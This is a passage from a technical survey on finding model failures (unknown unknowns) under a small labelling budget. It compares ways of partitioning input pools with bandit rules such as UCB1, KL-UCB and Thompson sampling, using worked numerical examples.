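
The entropy of the failures' distribution across regions is 0 bits if one region holds every failure, and it is highest if all regions hold equally many. Lower entropy was treated as better. Computing it requires the true label of every input, so it can be used to compare methods on benchmark data, but a tester can't use it to choose how to divide a new pool.

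They compared Descriptive Space Partitioning with three versions of k-means, which grouped the inputs by features alone, by confidence alone, or by confidence first and then features. Descriptive Space Partitioning had the lowest entropy on all four datasets, and using only features or only confidence gave much higher values. They also reassigned the inputs to regions at random, keeping the number and sizes of the regions the same. The original regions had 32% to 37% lower entropy than the random ones.

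The measure gives an odd answer for the five-region example, however:

| Region | Share of inputs | Share of failures | Failure rate relative to base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 9.1% | 0.23 |
| B | 30% | 13.6% | 0.45 |
| C | 20% | 18.2% | 0.91 |
| D | 9% | 40.9% | 4.5 |
| E | 1% | 18.2% | 18.2 |

The distribution of failures across regions has an entropy of about 2.13 bits. If failures were distributed in proportion to region size, as they roughly would be after random reassignment, the entropy would be 1.89 bits. By this measure the division is about 12% worse than random, even though a label spent in region E is 18 times as likely to reveal a failure as a label spent at random.

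Entropy doesn't account for the size of the regions. A random division puts about 40% of the failures in region A because region A is large. The actual division moves most of those failures into small regions. This is what a search needs, but it also makes the counts more even, which raises the entropy.

Comparing each region's share of failures with its share of inputs, w<sub>r</sub>, repairs the measure:

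$$D = \sum_r s_r \log_2 \frac{s_r}{w_r}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The ratio s<sub>r</sub>/w<sub>r</sub> is the region's failure rate divided by the base rate, so D is zero only if every region has the same failure rate. In the example, D is about 1.28 bits, which means that a typical failure (by geometric mean) lies in a region whose failure rate is 2<sup>1.28</sup>, or about 2.4, times the base rate.

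The result of 32% to 37% still holds despite this objection. An entropy well below that of random reassignment means that failures were not distributed in proportion to region size, so failure rates must have differed between regions. The ranking of the methods is less certain, because a method that makes fewer regions, or one very large region, can have a lower entropy without separating failures any better. Putting every input in a single region would give an entropy of 0, the best possible score, but also a divergence of 0, the worst possible score on that measure.

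Bansal and Weld used the k-means version with both confidence and features when they rebuilt the experiments. The bandit that lost to their coverage search therefore chose between k-means regions, and it might have done somewhat better with the original regions.

### Divisions that need no clustering

The tester can often use existing groups. *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers* (Ji, Logan and colleagues, 2020) groups inputs by predicted class, by confidence band, or by an attribute such as gender or race. These groups are easy to explain, and the first two require only the model's output.

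Dividing inputs by predicted class works well if there are many classes and the model is much weaker on some of them. Ji and colleagues measured how many labels they needed to identify the predicted class with the lowest accuracy. On ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, random sampling needed 96.9% of the 50,000 test labels and a bandit needed 9.3%. On DBpedia, a set of texts in 14 classes on which the model was 99% accurate, the bandit needed more labels than random sampling, 11.6% against 8.0%. These results cover only the search for the weakest region, which is one part of finding failures.

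Dividing the inputs by predicted class doesn't help find the white dogs, because the search covers only confident "cat" predictions, which would all fall in one region. Confidence bands have a similar weakness, because a classifier that relies on colour assigns about the same confidence to a white dog as to a white cat. Bands are more useful to a tester who wants to know where confidence is misleading, since the tester can compare each band's failure rate with the rate its confidence implies.

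For an agent, the natural division is one scenario per arm. All runs of a scenario share the same task, so no arm mixes easy and hard tasks. The drawback is that this can leave too many arms for the budget. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury have 70 scenarios, and their smallest budget is 50 runs, which is too few to try each scenario once. They therefore use runs of one scenario to help set the initial estimates for others with similar features.

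Results from earlier models can also show which inputs belong together. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) collected 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks, with results from 18 models, and kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one frontier model had failed. Saban grouped the tasks mainly by which models passed and failed them, with a small weight on the meaning of the text. This produced 25 clusters, most of which combined tasks from different benchmarks, such as general knowledge questions and programming tasks. Grouping by meaning alone produced 15 clusters and left 45% of the tasks unclustered, compared with 3% when grouping by both.

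To test whether the clusters helped with a model not used to form them, Saban left out one model at a time, rebuilt the clusters from the other 17, and used a small sample of tasks to rank the clusters by how weak the omitted model was on each. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, compares this ranking with the one based on all the tasks. It is 1 if the two rankings agree on every pair of clusters and about 0 if they are unrelated.

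| Tasks sampled | Random | Spread over benchmarks | Spread over clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 250 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

At 50 tasks the clusters reach 0.81 and random selection only 0.34, but the gap has almost closed by 250. Sampling from each benchmark reaches 0.64 at 50 tasks, so a division that takes no extra work already provides much of the gain. The drop from 0.81 to 0.74 between 50 and 100 tasks suggests a good deal of noise, and the intervals around those two figures are ±0.13 and ±0.11.

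The experiment measures how well a sample recovers a ranking of weaknesses, not how many failures it finds. The allocation is also fixed in advance, so the sampling isn't a bandit. Still, it is encouraging that failures of earlier models give some information about a new model, because a bandit needs regions whose failure rates differ for the model under test.

The clusters depend on verdicts for the earlier models, which is a problem for a tester with few labels. If those verdicts came from an answer key, the tester could use the same key to grade the new model on the whole pool and wouldn't need a search. The approach makes more sense when every new output needs its own verdict, as with long written answers, or when running the new model is expensive.

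### How many regions to draw

With too few regions, a region's average failure rate can hide a small group of inputs on which the model often fails. Suppose the tester's features can't separate region E from region A. The merged region has 4,100 inputs and 60 failures, a failure rate of 1.5%, which is lower than region C's. Forty labels there would find no failures more than half the time, and a bandit would reasonably spend its remaining labels elsewhere, missing a group of 100 inputs on which the model fails 40% of the time. The entropy would improve from 2.13 to 1.88 bits, while the divergence would fall from 1.28 to 0.55.

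Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that grouping inputs by similar features and confidence doesn't ensure that the model treats them alike, because an outside observer can't see which features it uses. Any region may therefore contain inputs that the model treats differently, and the region's failure rate is only an average over them.

Smaller regions are less likely to be mixed, but the tester has fewer labels for each. A budget of 200 labels allows 40 per region if there are five regions, but only two if there are 100. If the model fails on 40% of the inputs in a region, two labels there will miss the problem 36% of the time. Lakkaraju and colleagues' bandit begins by labelling one input in every region, so with 200 regions it would use the entire budget before making its first choice.

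Neither the entropy nor the divergence can determine how many regions to use. The entropy favours too few because merging regions never raises it, and the divergence favours too many because splitting regions never lowers it. If each of the 10,000 inputs were its own region, the divergence would reach its maximum of 5.5 bits, but labelling one input would reveal nothing about the others. Subtracting the divergence obtained after randomly reassigning inputs to regions, a step borrowed from Lakkaraju and colleagues' comparison, corrects the bias towards too many regions. Single-input regions then score zero, because their divergence is still 5.5 bits after reassignment. The five-region division loses only about 0.01 of its 1.28 bits.

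Researchers have mostly chosen the number of regions by other means. Bansal and Weld used the elbow method, which adds clusters until further ones make the groups only slightly more compact. This method doesn't account for the label budget. Haddadnia and colleagues derive a formula in which the best number grows with N<sup>2/3</sup>, but it balances the difficulty of the bandit problem against the computation needed to run a predictive model over a huge library. A tester who has already run the model on the pool doesn't need that computation. It seems sensible to base the number on the label budget instead, with few enough regions that each could receive several labels.

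### Searching without fixed regions

With a hard boundary, an input just inside a region counts fully towards that region's failure rate, while an input just outside doesn't count at all. Several methods drop the boundaries and let each label influence nearby inputs, with less influence further away.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2023), in *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms*, do this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs have correlated scores. A higher score means a higher chance of failure. The correlation between inputs x and x′ depends on the distance between their features,

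$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

multiplied by a similar term for their predicted classes. Suppose the tester records a failure as a score of +2. An unlabelled input whose correlation with that failure is 0.8 then has an estimated failure probability of about 0.82, if there are no other labels nearby. With a correlation of 0.1 the estimate is about 0.54, hardly different from the starting value of 0.5.

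The bandwidth h plays the same role as the number of regions in other methods. When h is very small, each label affects only its own input, as if every input were a region, and when h is very large, the whole pool behaves like one region. Nguyen and Nguyen set h from the average distance between inputs, which requires no labels.

Their search labels inputs in batches of 25. To avoid filling a batch with near-duplicates, it scores each possible batch by the determinant of a matrix,

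$$L = \vartheta S + (1 - \vartheta) P$$

where S holds the similarities between unlabelled inputs and P holds their estimated failure probabilities. With ϑ = 1 only variety counts. Two inputs with similarity s then score 1 − s², which is 1 for unrelated inputs and 0.19 for a pair with similarity 0.9. With ϑ = 0 the search simply takes the inputs most likely to fail.

The goal is to find groups of failures, which Nguyen and Nguyen define as at least ten misclassified inputs linked to one another as near neighbours. Once the search has confirmed a group, it treats the group's members as if they were correct, which pushes later labels elsewhere. They tested it on 15 image datasets of about 6,000 images each:

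| Method | Share of pool labelled before the first group | Groups found after labelling 10% | Groups found after labelling 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 33% | 1% | 6% |
| ϑ = 0 (likely failures only) | 11% | 24% | 33% |
| ϑ = 0.5 | 16% | 17% | 31% |
| ϑ = 1 (variety only) | 36% | 0% | 7% |

Sharing information between neighbours clearly helped, while choosing for variety alone did no better than random sampling. The size of the advantage depends partly on how success was defined. A group counts only when the tester has labelled ten linked failures, so any method that spreads its labels out will rarely confirm one. The budgets are also large, since 10% of the pool is about 600 labels. On the dataset with the most scattered errors, where only about one error in eight belonged to any group, no method had found a group after labelling 20% of the images.

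The features in these experiments came from the classifier's internal activations. This could be a problem if the classifier ignores nose shape, because its activations might place white dogs beside white cats. In one dataset, however, the groups included tilted photographs and pictures with dark backgrounds, so the activations preserved at least some differences a person would recognise.

Some methods fall between using fixed regions and using none. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) keeps cluster centres but gives an input less weight the farther it is from a centre. The weight is 0.61 at one typical cluster radius and 0.14 at two, so an input between two clusters can draw on both. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) applies a similar idea to prompts for language models. It runs every prompt five times,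 links prompts with similar meanings in a graph, and uses the graph and other features to predict which prompts would fail if run many more times. *ProbeLLM* forms its regions during the search. It uses tree search to write new test cases beyond a fixed pool, some on new topics and some close to earlier ones, and returns to branches where failures recur.

*A Region Selection Model to Identify Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (Dong, Zhang and Demartini, 2020) presents a method that redraws the region as labels arrive. It first groups the features from a general-purpose image network into as many clusters as there are classes. The candidate region consists of the images whose cluster disagrees with the classifier's prediction. The oracle labels images from this region, the method retrains the network on those labels, and the images on which the retrained network disagrees with the classifier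 become the next candidate region.

On 5,000 images of cats and dogs, this method found more unknown unknowns than the bandit or the coverage search. Even when 30% of the oracle's answers were wrong, it found about 320, while the coverage search found fewer than 200. But Dong and colleagues tested only this dataset, which favours the method. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, which includes many breeds of dog, so it could probably tell cats from dogs before the oracle had labelled anything. In effect, the tester had a second classifier without the first one's blind spot, and disagreement between the two was a strong sign of an error. For a task with no such model, the first candidate region would be much less informative.

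## Choosing which region to label next

After dividing the pool into regions, the tester needs a rule that uses the results so far to choose which region to label next. The hard case for any rule is a region with a few labels and no failures, because it may still contain failures.

The rules below assume that a region's failure rate stays the same throughout the search. This is nearly true of region A, which has 4,000 inputs, but less true of region E, which has 100. (For this reason Lakkaraju and colleagues use a *discounted* rule, which gives older labels less weight.)

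Suppose the tester in the five-region example has used 50 of the 200 labels, ten in each region. Region E produced four failures, region D one, and regions A, B and C none. Below, n is the number of labels used so far, n<sub>r</sub> is the number used in region r, and p̂<sub>r</sub> is the share of those that revealed a failure.

### Equal turns, greedy and epsilon-greedy

The simplest rule is to label one input from each region in a fixed order, then start again. The tester has just finished a round with region E, so region A would be next. The results never affect the choice, so regions A, B and C would receive 90 of the remaining 150 labels and reveal about one failure in total.

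Taking equal turns would put 40 of the 200 labels in region E, where random sampling puts two on average, and would find about 21 failures instead of 4.4. It does well here only because the small regions fail most. If the failures were concentrated in region A, equal turns would do worse than random sampling.

A *greedy* rule uses the results in the most direct way:

1. Calculate p̂<sub>r</sub> for every region, counting a region with no labels as 0.
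2. Label an input from the region with the highest value, and break ties at random.

The greedy rule, which picks the region with the highest observed failure rate, would choose region E, at 0.4. Its typical mistake is to settle on a region too early. At the start of a search, every region's observed rate is 0, so the rule picks at random until it finds a failure. That region then has the only rate above 0, so the rule keeps choosing it until it has no inputs left to label. The first failure comes from region E about 75% of the time and from region D about 19%. In the other 6.5% of searches, the tester spends the rest of the budget in a region where the model fails on at most 2% of inputs.

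*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows the same problem with three options that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Its greedy rule starts with an estimated success rate of 50% for each option. If the worst option succeeds on its first two tries, its estimate rises above 50% and is likely to stay there, so the rule may never try the others.

When failures are rare, that starting estimate has the opposite effect. Since 0.5 is higher than the failure rate of any region in the example, the estimate for a region with few labels is too high, and even a greedy rule keeps returning to it. In their two greedy-style rules, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury start each untried scenario even higher, at a failure rate of 1, so that the rule tries every scenario at least once.

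*Epsilon-greedy* adds exploration. It makes the greedy choice with probability 1 − ε and picks any region at random with probability ε. With ε = 0.1, the next label goes to region E with probability 0.9 + 0.1/5 = 92%, and to each of the other four regions with probability 2%.

This rule eventually escapes from a bad start, but it never stops exploring and it doesn't distinguish between doubtful regions and hopeless ones. Of the remaining 150 labels, about 12 would go to random picks outside region E, nine of them in regions A, B and C, however many clean results had already come from there. An obvious remedy is to let ε shrink as the labels accumulate. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, prove that this works in the long run with

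$$\varepsilon_n = \min\left(1, \frac{cK}{d^2 n}\right)$$

where K is the number of regions, c is a constant, and d is no larger than the gap between the two highest failure rates. The tester doesn't know that gap. Even with the correct value of 0.3 for regions D and E, and c = 5, about the size that the proof calls for, ε would stay at 1 for the first 278 labels. The whole budget of 200 would go on random exploration. A smaller c avoids this, but Auer and colleagues found no value that worked reasonably well on all their test problems, and a badly chosen one quickly made the results worse.

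### UCB1 and KL-UCB

An upper confidence bound directs exploration to the regions about which the tester knows least. Auer and colleagues' version, *UCB1*, begins with one label in every region. It then always labels the region with the highest value of

$$\hat{p}_r + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_r}}$$

The square root is the allowance for uncertainty. It shrinks as a region receives labels and grows slowly while other regions are labeled, so every region eventually gets labeled again. After 50 labels, ten of them in region E, that region's allowance is √(2 × 3.91 / 10) = 0.88, and its total is 1.28. All five regions have ten labels and therefore the same allowance, so UCB1 makes the same choice as the greedy rule.

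The total of 1.28 is meant as an upper bound on a failure rate, but a failure rate can't exceed 1. At the end of the search, with 40 labels in a region and 200 in all, the allowance is still √(2 × 5.30 / 40) = 0.51, which is larger than the biggest gap between any two regions in the example (0.395). UCB1 therefore treats a region with no failures in 40 labels as if the model might fail on half its inputs. If the model did fail that often, the chance of seeing no failures in 40 labels would be less than one in a trillion.

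The allowance is this large for two reasons. First, it has to cover any reward between 0 and 1, so it allows for as much random variation as a region with a 50% failure rate would show. Results vary much less when failures are rare. The variance of a single label is 0.25 at a failure rate of 50% but about 0.02 at 2%. Second, UCB1 allows only a tiny chance that a region's true failure rate lies above the bound. For a given number of labels in the region, that chance is at most 1/n<sup>4</sup>, or one in 1.6 billion after 200 labels in total.

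Auer and colleagues also prove a limit on the expected regret. If Δ<sub>r</sub> is the gap between region r's failure rate and the highest one, the regret is at most

$$8 \sum_{r:\,\Delta_r > 0} \frac{\ln n}{\Delta_r} + \left(1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}\right) \sum_r \Delta_r$$

For 200 labels in the five-region example, the limit is about 475 failures. But no rule could lose more than 80, the number 200 labels would yield at region E's rate. The guarantee is useful for long searches, but it offers little reassurance to a tester with a few hundred labels.

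"Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem" also proposes *UCB1-Tuned*, which replaces UCB1's allowance with one based on the observed variance. It did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all the paper's simulations, although the paper doesn't prove a limit on its regret. Its benefit is limited when failures are rare, because it adds an allowance to the variance too. If a region has received 40 of the 200 labels spent so far and none of them revealed a failure, the upper estimate of its variance is still at the cap of 0.25, and the allowance for its failure rate is 0.18.

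*KL-UCB* fits yes-or-no outcomes much better. Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, define a region's upper bound as the highest failure rate q that satisfies

$$n_r \, d(\hat{p}_r, q) \le \ln n, \qquad d(p, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Here d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, this time as a measure of how poorly a true rate of q would explain an observed rate of p. The procedure is:

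1. Label one input in every region.
2. For each region, start at the observed rate and raise q until n<sub>r</sub> × d reaches ln n.
3. Label an input from the region with the highest q, then return to step 2.

A computer finds q numerically, but for a region with no failures the formula reduces to

$$q = 1 - n^{-1/n_r}$$

If 40 of the first 200 labels went to one region and all 40 were clean, q is about 0.12, compared with UCB1's 0.51. If the model failed on 12% of the region, the chance of 40 clean labels in a row would be about one in 200. Garivier and Cappé's proof requires adding 3 ln(ln n) to the right-hand side, which would raise the bound to 0.23, but they recommend leaving this term out in practice.

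The difference matters most when even the worst region fails only occasionally. Take region E out of the example, so that the highest failure rate is region D's 10%, and suppose the observed rates match the true ones. Each rule then tends to spread its labels so that the regions' upper bounds stay roughly level, which gives the following approximate split of 200 labels:

| Rule | Region A | Region B | Region C | Region D | Expected failures |
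|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal turns | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 6.8 |
| UCB1 | 43 | 44 | 46 | 66 | 8.2 |
| KL-UCB | 25 | 27 | 32 | 117 | 12.8 |

UCB1 is barely better than taking turns. Garivier and Cappé compared KL-UCB with a UCB rule whose allowance for uncertainty was half of UCB1's. The difference between the two was larger in a simulation with ten options that gave rewards 1% to 10% of the time than in a test with reward rates of 80% and 90%.

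KL-UCB can still over-explore. If the model fails on 5% of inputs in the worst region, ruling out a region with no failures takes 104 labels in that region, the number needed to bring its bound below 5% (with n = 200). With many regions and low failure rates, the budget would run out long before any region could be ruled out.

Both rules also require rewards between 0 and 1. A tester who weights failures by an impact score of up to 5 must first divide the rewards by 5. A minor failure then counts as only 0.2, so UCB1's allowance is even larger relative to it.

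### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling picks the next region at random, giving each region a probability equal to its chance of being the best choice given the evidence so far. *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another* (Thompson, 1933) introduced the idea for small samples that receive different treatments. Russo and colleagues report that the academic literature largely ignored it until recently, although several people rediscovered it in the meantime.

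The rule describes what the tester believes about each region's failure rate with a *Beta distribution*. Beta(a, b) covers rates from 0 to 1, has an average of a/(a + b), and becomes narrower as a + b grows. The usual starting point, as in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011), is Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate as equally likely. The procedure is:

1. Start every region at Beta(1, 1).
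2. Draw one failure rate at random from each region's distribution.
3. Label an input from the region with the highest draw.
4. Add 1 to that region's a if the model failed or to its b if it didn't, then return to step 2.

After ten labels per region, region E has Beta(1 + 4, 1 + 6) = Beta(5, 7), region D has Beta(2, 10), and regions A, B and C each have Beta(1, 11). One set of draws might be 0.35 for E, 0.21 for D, and 0.04, 0.15 and 0.02 for A, B and C, so the next label would go to E. Another set might give D the highest value. Integrating over all possible draws gives E an 89.3% chance of being chosen, which is also the probability, given the labels and the starting beliefs, that E has the highest failure rate.

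The table shows how all six rules treat the same 50 labels:

| Rule | What it compares | A, B and C (each) | D | E | Next label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal turns | Position in the order | – | – | – | A |
| Greedy | Observed failure rate | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | E |
| Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.1) | Chance of being chosen | 2% | 2% | 92% | Usually E |
| UCB1 | Rate plus allowance | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.28 | E |
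| KL-UCB | Upper bound | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.80 | E |
| Thompson sampling | Chance of being chosen | 1.3% | 6.8% | 89.3% | Usually E |

This decision is easy, and only equal turns gets it wrong. The rules differ more in what they do afterwards. If the model kept failing on 40% of the examples labeled in region E, UCB1 would switch to region D after 13 more labels. KL-UCB would stay in region E for about 75 more, nearly using up the region, and the greedy rule wouldn't switch at all.

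At this point, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling both choose a region other than E about one time in ten. However, Thompson sampling is about five times as likely to try region D as region A, because region D's single failure makes it more likely to have a higher failure rate than E. Thompson sampling also explores less as evidence accumulates. With 40 labels in each region and the same failure rates, region D's draw would beat region E's well under 1% of the time, while epsilon-greedy would still pick at random about one time in ten.

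Thompson sampling's weakness here is its Beta(1, 1) prior, whose average of 50% is far too high when failures are rare. The error adds up over many regions. Suppose there are 100 regions and one has a known failure rate of 40%. Each of the others would need about nine labels with no failures, or roughly 900 in all, before even half of the rounds had no draw above 0.4 from any of them. A tester with 200 labels would use most of them on regions that had shown no failures.

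Narrowing the distributions can reduce exploration. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, Chapelle and Li tried multiplying both numbers by a constant. Doubling them, for example, turns Beta(5, 7) into Beta(10, 14), which has the same average and about half the variance. This often lowered the regret over moderate numbers of steps, but some runs had very large regret. The tester gets a better result on average but a greater risk of settling in the wrong region.

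### Starting beliefs

A better starting point should save labels, and the model's confidence is one place to look for it. Ji and colleagues start from the average confidence s<sub>r</sub> over all the unlabelled inputs in a region. Their formula describes accuracy. Turned round to describe failures, it is

$$\text{Beta}\big(N_0 (1 - s_r),\; N_0 s_r\big)$$

where N<sub>0</sub> is the strength of the belief, measured in labels. They set N<sub>0</sub> = 2, so the starting belief carries as much weight as two labels would.

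Suppose, as before, that the model's average confidence is 60% in region E and 98% in region D. Region E starts at Beta(0.8, 1.2), with an expected failure rate of 40%, which matches the true rate. Region D starts at Beta(0.04, 1.96), with an expected failure rate of 2%, when the true rate is 10%. The prior helps in this case because the search would start in region E before any labels were collected.

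Suppose that region E contains white dogs that the model calls cats with 98% confidence. It too would start at Beta(0.04, 1.96), although the model fails on 40% of it. The first labels would go to regions where the model has low confidence, but unknown unknowns are by definition errors made with high confidence, so they lie in other regions.

The belief about the white dogs, Beta(0.04, 1.96), is worth only two labels, so one failure would raise the estimated failure rate from 2% to 1.04/3, or 35%. But Thompson sampling would rarely choose the region for a first label as long as any other had a moderate failure rate. Because the first number in the Beta distribution is so close to zero, most of the probability is extremely near a failure rate of 0. Half of all draws are below about one in 80 million, and only 5.6% are above 0.1.

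Stronger beliefs also take more labels to correct. With N<sub>0</sub> = 100, four failures in ten labels would raise the estimate for the white dogs only to 6/110, or 5.5%, compared with 34% with N<sub>0</sub> = 2.

| Starting belief for the white dogs | Before any labels | After 1 failure in 1 label | After 4 failures in 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 67% | 42% |
| Confidence of 98%, N<sub>0</sub> = 2 | 2% | 35% | 34% |
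| Confidence of 98%, N<sub>0</sub> = 100 | 2% | 3% | 5.5% |

In Ji and colleagues' experiments, the confidence-based prior rarely hurt. It helped most on ImageNet, where the model's confidence ranked the classes well by accuracy, and less on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where the ten classes had similar accuracy. The results also seemed fairly robust to setting the prior's strength to 10 or 100. But each of their groups was a whole predicted class, and confidence is probably a better guide to a class's average accuracy than to a blind spot within it.

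A prior based on the model's confidence is less useful when the search covers only confident predictions. If every region's average confidence is between 90% and 98%, the expected failure rates all start between 2% and 10%, and the differences between them may come only from miscalibration. A cautious alternative is to give every region the same prior that failures are uncommon, such as Beta(1, 19). Its mean is 5%, and about one draw in seven is above 10%, so an untested region could still be chosen.

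### Contextual Thompson sampling

Results from other regions can also supply a starting belief. Ordinary Thompson sampling learns about each region separately. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's *contextual* version shares information between similar airline scenarios by adding a logistic regression, which turns a list of features into a probability. After every run, they refit the regression to all the runs so far and use it to predict a failure probability π<sub>i</sub> for every scenario, including those the agent has never attempted.

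The prediction enters the Beta distribution as *pseudo-counts*, which are imaginary results added to the real ones. For a scenario with f<sub>i</sub> failures in n<sub>i</sub> runs,

$$a_i = 1 + \lambda \pi_i + f_i, \qquad b_i = 1 + \lambda (1 - \pi_i) + n_i - f_i$$

The weight λ is 2, so the prediction counts as much as two runs. When λ = 0, the rule is ordinary Thompson sampling. The rest of the procedure is the same, except that the first run uses a randomly chosen scenario and each draw is multiplied by the scenario's impact score before the comparison.

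Suppose the regression gives a new scenario a failure probability of 0.6. Its distribution is then Beta(1 + 2 × 0.6, 1 + 2 × 0.4) = Beta(2.2, 1.8), which has a mean of 0.55. This scenario gets the highest draw, so the tester runs it, and the agent fails. Refitting the regression raises the predicted failure probability for this scenario to, say, 0.65, and for a similar scenario the agent hasn't attempted from 0.50 to 0.56.

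| Scenario | Before the run | Average | After the run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one that failed | Beta(2.2, 1.8) | 0.55 | Beta(3.3, 1.7) | 0.66 |
| A similar one, never run | Beta(2.0, 2.0) | 0.50 | Beta(2.12, 1.88) | 0.53 |

The first scenario's a is now 1 + 2 × 0.65 + 1 = 3.3. The new prediction replaces the old one, so the pseudo-counts always add up to 2 and real results soon outweigh them. After ten runs with one failure, a prediction of 0.6 gives an average of 3.2/14 = 0.23, and a prediction of 0.1 gives 2.2/14 = 0.16. This fits Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's finding that the context helped only at their two smallest budgets, 50 and 100 runs.

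The method counts some evidence twice because a scenario's own failures are used in both f<sub>i</sub> and the regression that produces π<sub>i</sub>. The effect is small with a weight of 2. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury call the method an approximation and suggest a full Bayesian model for larger collections of scenarios.

A tester with regions instead of scenarios could use the same formula, with features such as the average length of the inputs or the conditions in a region's description. The regression would be of little use with only five regions, because there would be too few to compare. It makes more sense with dozens of regions, where Beta(1, 1) wastes the most labels. Unlike the model's confidence, the regression is based on actual failures, so it can show that the model does poorly on white animals even if its confidence is high for every one.

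### Labelling in batches

The procedures so far require each verdict before the next input is chosen. In practice, a tester may send 20 inputs to an expert and get all the answers back the next day. Because no new results arrive while the tester is choosing the batch, a deterministic rule such as greedy, UCB1 or KL-UCB would pick all 20 inputs from the same region.

Once each region has ten labels, this would do no harm, since a batch of 20 from region E should contain about eight failures. It is riskier early on. Suppose the tester has labelled one input in each region and, by chance, the only failure came from region C, where the model fails on just 2% of inputs. All three rules would put the next 20 labels in region C, and that batch would contain 0.4 failures on average.

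Thompson sampling can make a new set of draws for each label in the batch. Region C now has Beta(2, 1) and the others have Beta(1, 2), so region C has the highest draw 61% of the time and each of the others about 10%. On average, 12 labels go to region C and two to each other region, for an expected 1.2 failures. Taking equal turns would find 2.1 on average. Thompson sampling does worse here because it favors region C after only one label per region, which is too little evidence to act on.

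Chapelle and Li measured the cost of delay in a simulation of news recommendation with a million choices between ten articles. The articles had widely varying success rates, averaging 50%, and new ones occasionally replaced old ones. The table shows the regret, so lower is better:

| Results arrive every | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 24,145 | 9,105 |
| 10 steps | 25,662 | 9,049 |
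| 100 steps | 37,141 | 11,550 |
| 1,000 steps | 226,220 | 59,256 |

Thompson sampling performed no worse when results arrived in batches of ten, and its lead over UCB grew as the delay increased. These figures don't carry over to a search for rare failures with 200 labels, where a batch of 100 would be half the budget. But Chapelle and Li's explanation, that random choices limit the harm from being wrong about which option is best, applies to batches of any size.

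To find the m weakest groups instead of the single weakest, Ji and colleagues draw once for every group, rank the draws, and label one input from each of the top m groups. This guarantees variety within a batch, but sometimes too much. With five regions and m = 3, at least two labels in every batch would go to regions other than E, and with m = 5 the method is the same as taking equal turns.

A tester using a UCB rule can count pending labels in n and n<sub>r</sub> as soon as they go out, without changing the observed failure rates. The allowance for the favoured region then shrinks within the batch. In the example with the unlucky start, UCB1 would assign three labels to region C before assigning any to the others. Small batches at the beginning help any of these rules because the first few results change the estimates most. The batches can grow once the favoured region has more results.

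## Regions that run out and failures that repeat

Region E has only 100 inputs, so a tester with 200 labels can use it up. And once the tester has found ten white dogs that the model calls cats, an eleventh adds little. The standard bandit rules don't account for either problem, because they assume that a gambler can pull an arm forever and that every win is worth as much as the last.

### Discounted UCB and the Bandit for Unknown Unknowns

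Lakkaraju and colleagues designed their search rule to handle depletion, the shrinking of a region as labelled inputs leave it. They argue that each label changes the concentration of failures in its region, so rules for fixed rewards, such as UCB1, are unsuitable. They start instead from *discounted UCB*, which gives recent results more weight. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, credit the rule to Kocsis and Szepesvári and analyse it for rewards that change abruptly at unknown times, as when a radio channel becomes busy.

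Let u<sub>j</sub> be the reward from the j-th label and v<sub>j</sub> its weight. The rule labels one input in every region and then always picks the region with the highest value of

$$\frac{1}{m_r}\sum_{j \text{ in } r} v_j u_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln \sum_s m_s}{m_r}}, \qquad m_r = \sum_{j \text{ in } r} v_j$$

where m<sub>r</sub> is the *effective* number of labels in region r. With every weight equal to 1, this is UCB1. Discounted UCB sets v<sub>j</sub> = ρ<sup>n−j</sup> after n labels, for some ρ between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.8, a result from ten labels ago has a weight of 0.11, and the whole search never counts as more than 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 labels.

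These weights shrink even for a region that the tester isn't labeling. That suits a radio channel, which can become busy while nobody is watching it. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* classifies Garivier and Moulines' problem as *restless*, meaning that an arm can change at any time. A region in a fixed pool is *rested*, because it changes only when the tester labels something in it.

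Lakkaraju and colleagues' own rule, the *Bandit for Unknown Unknowns*, uses this difference. Its weights depend only on the region's size:

$$v_j = \frac{\text{inputs left in the region now}}{\text{inputs left in the region just after label } j}$$

Suppose region E has received 40 labels, so 60 inputs are left. After its tenth label there were 90 left, so that label now has a weight of 60/90 = 0.67. The first label has a weight of 60/99 = 0.61 and the latest has a weight of 1. Together the 40 labels count as 30.9. Labels in other regions don't affect these weights, and the tester has no ρ to choose. (The paper's prose gives the ratio upside down, which would make old labels count for more, but its formula has it this way round.)

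### The failure rate of what is left

Discounting old labels makes sense if the region they describe has since changed in a predictable way. The calculation below, which is not in Lakkaraju and colleagues' paper, suggests that random draws don't cause such a change.

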